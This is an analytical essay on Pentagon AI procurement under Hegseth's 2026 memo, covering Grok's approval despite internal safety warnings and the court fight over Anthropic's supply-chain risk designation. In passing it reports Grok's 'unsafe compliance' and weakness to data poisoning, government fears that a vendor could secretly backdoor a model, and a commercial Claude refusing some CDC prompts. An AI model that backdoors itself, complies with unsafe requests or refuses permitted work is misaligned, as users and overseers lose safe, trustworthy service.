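Hegseth's memo to senior Pentagon leaders (Department of War, 2026) changes what helps a vendor win a contract. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, must arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. CDAO also had 90 days to write benchmarks for a model's objectivity, another primary criterion, and the department had 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. None of the criteria concerns how well a vendor protects its model weights. A vendor with spare engineers therefore has more reason to assign them to faster delivery than to defending its research cluster. Holland & Knight still expects the Pentagon to hold contractors to strict cybersecurity standards, and it probably will, but the existing standards mostly protect the government's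 data.

The memo requires CDAO to measure "deployment velocity" every month for seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, and report the results to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO also ranks a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and what it does for their missions. A project leader who spends six weeks checking a vendor's defences will look slow in at least one of these reports, and none of them will show whether the check prevented a theft. In her July letter, Warren complained that the Pentagon's announcement of its May agreements cited only usage figures as evidence of success, including tens of millions of prompts in five months.

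The memo also makes it harder for an office to refuse CDAO's request for data than to grant it, because the office has seven days to justify a refusal to the under secretary but does not have to justify granting the request. Hegseth lists authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He wants offices to accept each other's ATOs instead of repeating the work. This would save a lot of effort, but it would also spread the effects of a poor first review, as happened when other agencies adopted GCC High after the Justice Department approved it.

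The under secretary set up a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It can refer other problems to higher officials for a quick decision. In a speech three days after the memo, Hegseth said the department would treat barriers such as ATOs and testing as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers". Lopez reported the speech in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

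The board could probably waive some of the detailed rules behind an ATO, because many of them, including the Impact Levels, come from department policy or NIST publications. It cannot waive section 1513, which requires the secretary to weigh security against delay, but it is less clear whether the board could waive the requirements that the secretary writes under that section.

Neither the Pentagon nor the press appears to have named anything the board has waived. The board may have waived pointless paperwork, something important, or nothing at all. A published waiver would show that officials knew about a weakness and chose to accept it. If any waivers stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials accepted a weakness or failed to notice it.

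The 30-day target looks very short compared with the usual reviews. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at CDAO, said in NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each waited more than a year for approval after submitting their paperwork. If a vendor releases a major model every three months, a year-long review of each one would leave the Pentagon about four models behind. The target is realistic only if assessors approve the service once and then do a light check of each new model.

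A light check of a new model may be less harmful to weight security than it sounds, because the model usually sits in the same data centres as the old one, behind the same defences. One thorough inspection could therefore remain useful for several models, whereas tests of a model's behaviour have to start again each time. But a much more capable model is more attractive to thieves, and with a light check there is a risk that nobody asks whether the old defences are still good enough.

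The target period also starts at public release, weeks or months after the weights first exist. Assessors could inspect the vendor's defences before release and still meet the target. The memo neither forbids nor calls for this.

### The military case for speed

Hegseth argues that AI will change how wars are fought over the next decade, and that the United States is racing to learn how to use it. In his view, the country has the best models, plenty of computing power and capital, and data from two decades of military operations that no rival can copy. But it benefits from these only if military units try the models, report what works within days and get improved versions before an enemy can adapt. He also argues that newer models are both more capable and more robust, so a department that relies on old ones is less safe in some ways.

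This is a serious argument, because a commander who goes without a useful tool for a year also faces danger, although no security assessment records it. An assessor who is blamed only for approving bad products will tend to ignore that danger, so a secretary can reasonably press the assessor to consider it.

Hegseth goes further and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. This is risk acceptance, announced in advance for every model. Officials can still estimate a particular risk honestly, write it down and approve the model anyway, but they have little reason to spend time and money on the estimate if they already know the answer will be yes.

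The sentence is about behaviour rather than theft. When the risk is theft, a race is a reason both to hurry and to protect the weights, because a rival that steals them gets the model without having to catch up. Suppose skipping a security review gets a model to the armed forces two months sooner, while a theft would shorten the country's lead by 12 months. If a month is worth the same in both cases, skipping the review makes sense if it raises the chance of theft by less than two-twelfths, or about 17 percentage points. Few single reviews can reduce the risk by that much, so Hegseth is right on these invented numbers.

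But these numbers favor his side by overstating the harm of delay. When one department waits two months for one model, the country loses less than two months of its lead, because the AI companies keep working and other customers keep using the model. If it loses the equivalent of half a month, the threshold falls to about 4 points, and a good review might well be worth the delay. Often the review need not delay the Pentagon at all, as when the flaw is in a vendor's research cluster.

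Rapid deployment can also create more copies of a model to guard. Hegseth wants to put the latest models at every level of the department and expand its computing power "from datacenters to the edge". An agreement that keeps the model in the cloud, like OpenAI's, avoids most of these extra copies.

### The cut to the testing office

Seven months before the memo, Hegseth had cut back the Pentagon's main independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It reports to both the secretary and Congress, which gives it some independence from the people who buy the weapons.

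Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which he said hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

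GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. For about two months, they also had trouble getting test data that a contractor managed. They worried that the armed services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests.

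In August 2026, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth in a letter to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited figures from GAO's full report showing that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. Each post went from covering about two programmes to nearly six. The lawmakers also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, and that as of May the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts.

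These figures are about weapons, and GAO does not describe the office as inspecting AI companies' data centres, so the cut probably did not end any review of model weights. But Hegseth made the cut before he awarded most of the 2025 AI contracts, and it shows that he was willing to shrink an independent assessor that he thought was slowing deployment. The cut also left the department with fewer experienced testers to lend to any new review of AI vendors.

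### How Grok reached the Pentagon's networks

Several parts of the government examined Grok, and they had different stakes in the result. Much of what the public knows about their views comes from unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024. According to people familiar with that classified review, it found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models, including Anthropic's Claude. This discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. People familiar with the matter also said that CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok under President Biden. They said that the data xAI had used for training was hard to trace, that the model had weak safeguards, and that xAI had not tried hard enough to find flaws by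 attacking its own technology.

In October 2024, CDAO began planning what became the 2025 awards. Parham, who worked on them until he left in March 2025, told NBC News that nobody had discussed them with xAI before he left. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said of the company's later inclusion. He said xAI had not been through the long government approval process that Anthropic and OpenAI had completed, and was "far, far, far, far behind" them.

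CDAO awarded xAI its contract in July, days after Grok had produced a string of antisemitic posts. The office did not answer NBC's questions about why it had chosen the company, and xAI did not respond. The Pentagon said that several leading models had produced "questionable outputs" and that the risks "did not warrant excluding use of these capabilities" from its prototype work. It added that every company would need authorization before its models ran on government networks.

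The General Services Administration (GSA) then became a buyer too. In September 2025 it agreed to a price of 42 cents per agency for Grok through March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing service, promoted the deal.

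In his speech of 12 January 2026, Hegseth promised that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) noted that the speech came days after an outcry over sexualised deepfakes that Grok had made of people without their consent. Musk said in January that xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers.

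Meanwhile, a GSA team that studies AI sent the agency's leaders a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal. GSA had kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. People familiar with the matter said officials were nevertheless told to put xAI's logo on the site. Gruenbaum replied that GSA had evaluated Grok rigorously, followed its normal procedures and would "keep it on schedule".

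The Pentagon's own specialists also had doubts. Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, led the division responsible for red-teaming frontier models, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and whether it met government standards. Johnson stepped down in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. When the newspaper contacted him, he pointed only to a farewell post praising his team and saying it had faced "impossible situations".

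About ten days later, a defence official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). The company had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, which Anthropic was refusing, and the Pentagon thought it might soon need a replacement for Claude. After the Journal asked about the warnings, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. The part of his statement that the newspaper quoted did not address the warnings. Musk and xAI did not respond.

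xAI does seem to have replied in private. *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a short digest of news reports from Particle, says that GSA's administrator took his concerns to the White House, whose chief of staff then called the company. xAI reportedly told her that it had a separate platform for government users and was working on safety fixes. This is a third-hand account of a phone call, and it does not specify the fixes.

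On 15 March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the agreement and for his department's communications with xAI. She also asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI address the concerns that the NSA, GSA and Johnson had raised, and whether it had tested Grok as it would normally test a purchase. She set a deadline of 30 March for his reply. There appears to be no public reply, and in July she was still asking how the terms of xAI's February agreement compared with those the Pentagon had agreed with eight companies in May.

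Grok finally appeared on GenAI.mil on 31 August. By then the Pentagon was calling it Starshield AI's Grok for Government, which is consistent with xAI's reported claim that it has a separate government platform. Axios had listed Grok as available on the military's unclassified systems in February, so some staff may have used it before it appeared on GenAI.mil.

The launch came seven months after the date Hegseth had promised, so his deadlines did not simply override the approval process. The delay probably had a cause that affected both Grok and ChatGPT, such as contracts, engineering or the ordinary pace of authorization, rather than the warnings about Grok. The Pentagon had also promised ChatGPT for the platform, and Vincent reported that it joined on the same day, though no one had raised similar alarms about it.

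### Who objected, and what they had at stake

| Who judged Grok | Stake in the decision | Reported view |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, November 2024 | Part of the Pentagon, which had not yet given xAI an award | Security concerns that other models did not have |
| CDAO under Biden | Buys AI for the Pentagon | Declined to pursue it |
| GSA's AI team | Works for an agency that had negotiated a deal for Grok | Too willing to comply with unsafe requests |
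| GSA's head of purchasing | Promoted that deal | Rigorously evaluated; keep to the schedule |
| Pentagon's responsible AI team | Part of the department that had given xAI an award | Safety problems; doubts about government standards |
| Pentagon leaders, 2025–26 | Wanted fast deployment and an alternative to Claude | Risks did not justify leaving xAI out |

Grok's critics all worked for buyers. GSA had negotiated the deal for Grok, and the NSA answers to the same secretary who wanted to deploy it. This suggests that buying from a vendor is not enough to make an agency lenient. The disagreement was within the agencies, between the staff who test models and the officials responsible for buying and deploying them.

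This suggests that a person's job may matter more than their agency. It also fits how an ATO works. The assessors may be independent, but the official who signs often needs the system, so even accurate findings may not affect the decision.

The testers also have an interest in reporting faults, since they get little credit for saying that a model is fine and may get the blame if it later causes problems. Reviewers who were satisfied with Grok had less reason to talk to a reporter, so the testers may have been more divided than the Journal's account suggests.

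The NSA's finding is a limited test of independence because its review took place eight months before the xAI award, when CDAO was not interested in Grok. It shows that a Pentagon agency can judge a vendor harshly when nobody senior wants the product, but not what the NSA would have written in February 2026, when the secretary was promising to put Grok on every network.

The same office, CDAO, turned Grok down under one administration and gave xAI an award under the next. The reversal seems to reflect a change in what the leaders wanted, though xAI had also been developing the model in the meantime, and a prototype award is a smaller commitment than putting a model into regular use.

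### Why the Pentagon may have gone ahead

An outsider can't show that the wish for speed distorted anyone's judgment without knowing what the Pentagon's leaders believed about Grok. There is little sign that they misread the evidence. Their own specialists had described the problems to them in memos, and the department publicly acknowledged in 2025 that the model carried risks. The leaders may have convinced themselves that the problems were minor, but no public document shows this.

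Open risk acceptance fits better, because the Pentagon named a risk in its 2025 statement and said it was not large enough to exclude the product. Hegseth's memo then made accepting such risks a general policy. But the department has not published a record of the February decision that lists the concerns, estimates how serious they were or gives its reasons for going ahead. FedRAMP at least wrote down why it approved GCC High.

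Fixes to Grok may partly explain its approval. The version the NSA had examined was 15 months old by the time of the classified agreement, a long time for an AI model. xAI later restricted Grok's image tools and, according to the Particle account, was working on other changes. But people who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal in February that recent tests still showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. If xAI was still working on fixes after the agreement, the Pentagon signed before they were ready, though xAI may have finished them by the August launch six months later.

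Senator Elizabeth Warren and the consumer group Public Citizen suspect political favour. In September 2025, Warren questioned whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration" for the award (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Musk had been a White House adviser earlier that year, with access to sensitive contracting data. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* attributed Grok's arrival on classified systems to "political favoritism". xAI's late and unexplained inclusion is the best evidence for this view.

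The timing fits that explanation poorly, though, because when CDAO made the award, Musk and President Trump were feuding publicly and Trump had threatened Musk's government contracts. There were also ordinary reasons to include xAI. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NBC News that the department benefits from working with as many organisations as possible. By February 2026 there was a more specific reason, since xAI would accept terms that Anthropic would not. In March the Pentagon put a former official of DOGE, the cost-cutting team Musk had led, in charge of its AI efforts, as KSL's *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* reported. That appointment came after the classified agreement, so it could only have affected later decisions.

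The reviewers and the leaders may also have been answering different questions. The GSA team's phrase "unguarded configurations" suggests that it tested Grok without the extra safeguards that a government service could add. Johnson's team asked whether the model met government standards of ethics. The assessors behind an Impact Level 5 approval mainly check whether the cloud environment protects the data in it, so a model could fail the first two tests and pass the third.

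According to the Journal's sources, officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that complies with dangerous requests is a poor choice for most staff, though it may help someone who has to play the enemy. If the Pentagon had approved Grok only for such work, its decision would be easy to reconcile with the warnings, but it put Grok on a platform meant for more than 3 million people.

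Several of these explanations could be true together, and we can't tell from the approval alone which ones are. A reader might initially see a 30% chance that the wish to deploy distorted the Pentagon's judgment. Suppose the reader also expects approval in 90% of cases where it did and 60% where it did not, since accepted risks, fixes or favour could also lead to approval. Learning that the Pentagon approved Grok should then raise the reader's estimate only to 39% (0.27 ÷ 0.69).

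A document showing that someone had softened an assessor's finding to meet a deadline would be much stronger evidence. If such a document had a 20% chance of surfacing when judgment was distorted, and a 1% chance otherwise, finding one would raise the probability of distortion from the original 30% to about 90%. Johnson's memos, the GSA report and the Pentagon's replies to them are the obvious places to look. Congress can demand them, and Warren has already asked for much of this material.

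### What the warnings had to do with weights

GSA's team was worried about what Grok would do when asked, and none of the concerns in these public accounts is about someone stealing its weights. Data poisoning is a form of tampering that an attacker can often carry out without getting into the developer's network. Untraceable training data makes poisoning harder to rule out, but it does not make the finished model easier to copy.

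In her March letter, Warren asked how the Pentagon would stop Grok from leaking military information and protect it from cyberattacks that could corrupt its answers. She also pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results in 2025. That failure to protect customers' data might make an assessor question xAI's security in general, but it is weak evidence about how well xAI protects its model weights, which a company would normally store separately from customer data and guard more closely.

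The NSA's review is the one unknown, because the "security concerns" that people described to the Journal could include theft by a foreign state. But the same people described a review of language models, which the NSA could have done without inspecting xAI's buildings, networks or staff. Unless the agency releases more, citing the review as a warning about xAI's weight security is a guess.

Grok's later approvals do not settle the matter either, because neither Impact Level 5 nor a separate government platform would protect the copies of the model that xAI's researchers use.

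Grok's strongest critics, who had the least reason to hurry, do not seem to have raised the risk of theft either. It is therefore hard to blame the lack of attention to theft on the wish for speed.

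## When the buyer turns against a vendor

Within days of agreeing to put Grok on its classified networks, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, whose model was already on them, a danger to its supply chain. A buyer that has fallen out with a vendor has a motive to underrate the vendor's security. The official who wrote the security assessment of Anthropic had spent three months negotiating with the company. Two lawsuits made his assessment and many of his emails public, so outsiders can examine this decision more closely than any of the Pentagon's approvals.

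### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Judge Rita Lin's account of the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

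At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received approval at FedRAMP's high level and at Impact Levels 4 and 5.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was therefore more about who would decide how the military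 could use Claude than about anything the Pentagon said it planned to do.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

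### Two laws and several dates

Some accounts date the designation to February and others to March, because Hegseth announced it before making it formal. On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. The formal decision is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March, after it had sued. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first applied to an American company.

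Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 to stop hostile parties from slipping malicious code or parts into military systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers agencies across the government.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
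| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or manipulate information technology that an agency buys, or extract data from it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| The company's chance to respond first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the secretary can postpone if the need is urgent |
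| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws are about tampering and disruption, so a supplier that is merely expensive or hard to deal with should not qualify under either. But "any person" fits an American company more easily than "adversary" does, which may partly explain why the two courts disagreed.

### The security case against Anthropic

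Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", meaning the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his account, the danger grew during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

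Some of this had a basis. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. And in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

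The most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, did not hold up in the California lawsuit. Anthropic's executives stated that once the company hands over a finished model, it can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. This evidence came from the company's own staff, but the Pentagon had good reason to contradict it and did not.

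The government argued that Anthropic might secretly poison its next model, and that this would be hard to detect. The worry is reasonable in principle, because tests can miss hidden behaviour, and a company with strong views about how people should use its product might have a motive to build some in. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to, and did not claim that its audit of the existing software had found anything.

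### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation broke section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms.

The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before a designation under section 3252, but Michael wrote it instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office that job for AI, but he did not say that anyone had changed the rule or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. Michael was bargaining with the vendor, and the intelligence under secretary was not.

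Michael completed his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Before then, the Pentagon's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic. A contractor had prepared a due diligence report two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but it contained no evidence of the risks that Michael later described. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not discuss any alternatives, although the law required him to. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext.

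The judge struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose other vendors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under section 4713. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s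 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract and seeking more business. In his account, the Pentagon acted against the company only when Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential to national security. Judge Lin, considering the same weeks, had noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, following months of polite private disagreement.

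The majority deferred heavily to the military. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority again left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology. It decided that he had enough support for his judgment, without deciding that he was right.

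Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to address the First Amendment question.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the exclusion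 under section 4713 therefore still appeared to be in force, although Judge Lin had struck down the one under section 3252.

Judges Lin and Katsas disagree about the law and about the motive for the designation, but neither traced it to a discovery about Claude. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had provoked it, and Katsas thought it resulted from the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

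### Bargaining pressure or a judgment about control

There is a good case that the Pentagon used the designation as a bargaining tool. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it if the company missed a deadline, and his alternative was to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Michael kept negotiating with the company after calling it an unacceptable threat. From April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited in the California ruling said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The Pentagon treated Claude as indispensable when it wanted unrestricted use, then as dangerous once Anthropic refused. Those positions look as conveniently inconsistent as MetLife's did to the Supreme Court.

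The Pentagon's defenders can answer some of this. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and the more an army depends on a tool, the more it matters who controls it. If the danger came from the contract terms, Anthropic could have removed it by signing, so Michael had no reason to stop negotiating. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. (Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position in the case.)

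This defence is strongest as a reason not to buy Claude. A general can reasonably refuse a tool whose maker wants a say in how it is used, even if the maker would never sabotage anything. But the Pentagon could have chosen another vendor, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government argued in California that declining to buy Claude itself would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to address it.

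The defence also fits badly with the government's later argument about poisoned models. A contract would not stop a company from secretly poisoning its next model, and the government told Judge Lin that this danger existed regardless of its contractual rights. If Michael believed that in March, it is hard to see why he was close to a deal. He might have thought that a company's willingness to sign showed it could be trusted, but then the security finding would depend on the outcome of the negotiation.

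The government's lawyers also described the section 3252 designation as quite narrow. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately. The designation's narrowness may only reflect the limits of the statute, but someone who seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would presumably worry about code Claude had written.

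Michael may still have been sincere. He had spent months arguing with the company, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that people's estimates tend to shift towards the side they are working for. A negotiator who feels that a supplier has wronged him may come to believe it is dangerous, which is a good reason to have someone else write the assessment.

### OpenAI and xAI in the same weeks

The Pentagon signed classified agreements with xAI and OpenAI while it was breaking with Anthropic, so we can compare how it treated three vendors at almost the same time.

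| Vendor | "All lawful uses" | Vendor's control over the model in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused, because of two uses | None, on evidence the government did not dispute | Designated a supply-chain risk |
| OpenAI | Accepted, alongside written limits | Company says it runs the safety controls in the cloud | Classified agreement |
| xAI | Accepted | Not public | Classified agreement, despite staff warnings about Grok |

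OpenAI's deal is the most revealing comparison because the company says it kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early March it announced stronger wording against surveillance of Americans. The main difference seems to be that OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general rule and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses even where the law allowed them. The Pentagon could reasonably prefer OpenAI's terms because they leave more of the decision to the government.

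OpenAI, though, looks no safer than Anthropic on the technical danger in Michael's memo. A company that operates its own safety controls in the cloud can probably change how the service behaves while people are using it, which Anthropic could not do with Claude. If a vendor's ability to interfere were the main concern, the Pentagon should have examined OpenAI's arrangement at least as closely. It may have done so without the public knowing, since much of that contract is still secret. But the public evidence fits the simpler explanation that the Pentagon treated the vendors differently because of the terms they would sign.

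Amodei also criticised OpenAI's deal, calling the safety layer in the agreement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His view calls for the same caution as Michael's, because OpenAI had just won the business that his company was losing.

### Whether anyone raised the theft of weights

According to the California ruling, Michael's reasons concerned shutdown, altered behaviour, hidden flaws and trust, not the theft of Claude's weights. The main passages quoted from the appeals court's majority are about contract terms and models that might fail in an operation. The Pentagon's earlier approvals also provide little evidence about the risk of theft, since even the facility clearance mainly establishes that a company can be trusted with classified information.

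The two laws would also fit weight theft poorly. Section 3252 covers subverting a military system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. A spy who copies Claude's weights from Anthropic's research cluster does none of those things to a Pentagon system. Section 4713 mentions extracting data, so a lawyer might apply it to weights stolen from a government server, but it would be harder to apply to the copies a vendor keeps for itself.

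Excluding a vendor would be an odd remedy for poor security. It might remove the vendor's software from military networks, but the vendor would still have its model weights, and a foreign state could still steal them. The Pentagon would also lose much of its power to demand better protection. Even section 1513, the 2025 law on AI security, may not apply to a vendor that the Pentagon has excluded.

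There is no public sign that anyone compared how well Anthropic and OpenAI guarded their model weights when the Pentagon shut out one as a danger and gave the other classified work. Security reviews reported in December 2026 gave the two companies similar ratings, which suggests that weight security does not explain the different treatment. But those reviews came months later and may not describe either company as it was in March.

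### Evidence that does not depend on the quarrel

The Pentagon could have made its finding much easier to believe by asking the under secretary for intelligence, in the autumn of 2025 before the talks soured, whether any AI vendor could alter or shut down a model in military use. Examiners would have put the same questions to every company and checked the answers with the engineers who run the systems. They would probably have learned that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once it was deployed, and they might have found that another vendor had more control. Hegseth could still have rejected Anthropic's terms, but he would have had to cite those terms as his reason.

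The government should also have shown Anthropic the accusation before reaching its decision. Judge Lin found that the company could readily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude. A vendor's answer is self-interested, but an assessor can test it if the point is technical. Nobody can test a company's trustworthiness that way, so a finding based on trust is hard to separate from the assessor's feelings about the company.

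Weight security is easier to check independently than loyalty is. An assessor can read the access logs, try to break in and count the people who can copy a model, and the results should be the same whether or not the vendor has signed a contract. If a buyer condemned a vendor's defences during a dispute, a second assessor could repeat these checks.

But the vendor would have to cooperate, and the Anthropic case gives vendors a reason to be less open. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. One of them, CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling has widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors more uncertain. If a company discovers that hundreds of its researchers can copy its best model, it may hesitate to tell a customer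 that could use the admission against it in the next negotiation.

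## Giving the judgment to someone other than the buyer

A company might admit more about its weaknesses to an assessor that isn't also its customer. But an assessor that buys nothing can still answer to someone who wants the product deployed. An assessor also needs technical skill, access to the company, and either the power to order a fix or the support of someone who has that power.

### Seven possible assessors

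| Assessor | Does it buy from the vendor? | Who controls its budget and leaders? | Technical skill | Access to the company | Power to compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Pentagon office | Its department does | Mainly the defence secretary | Depends on staffing | Through contracts | None, unless Congress grants it |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its department does, and it reportedly uses Claude Mythos | Defence secretary and president | Probably the best on foreign hackers | Contracts and voluntary partnerships | Little over private networks |
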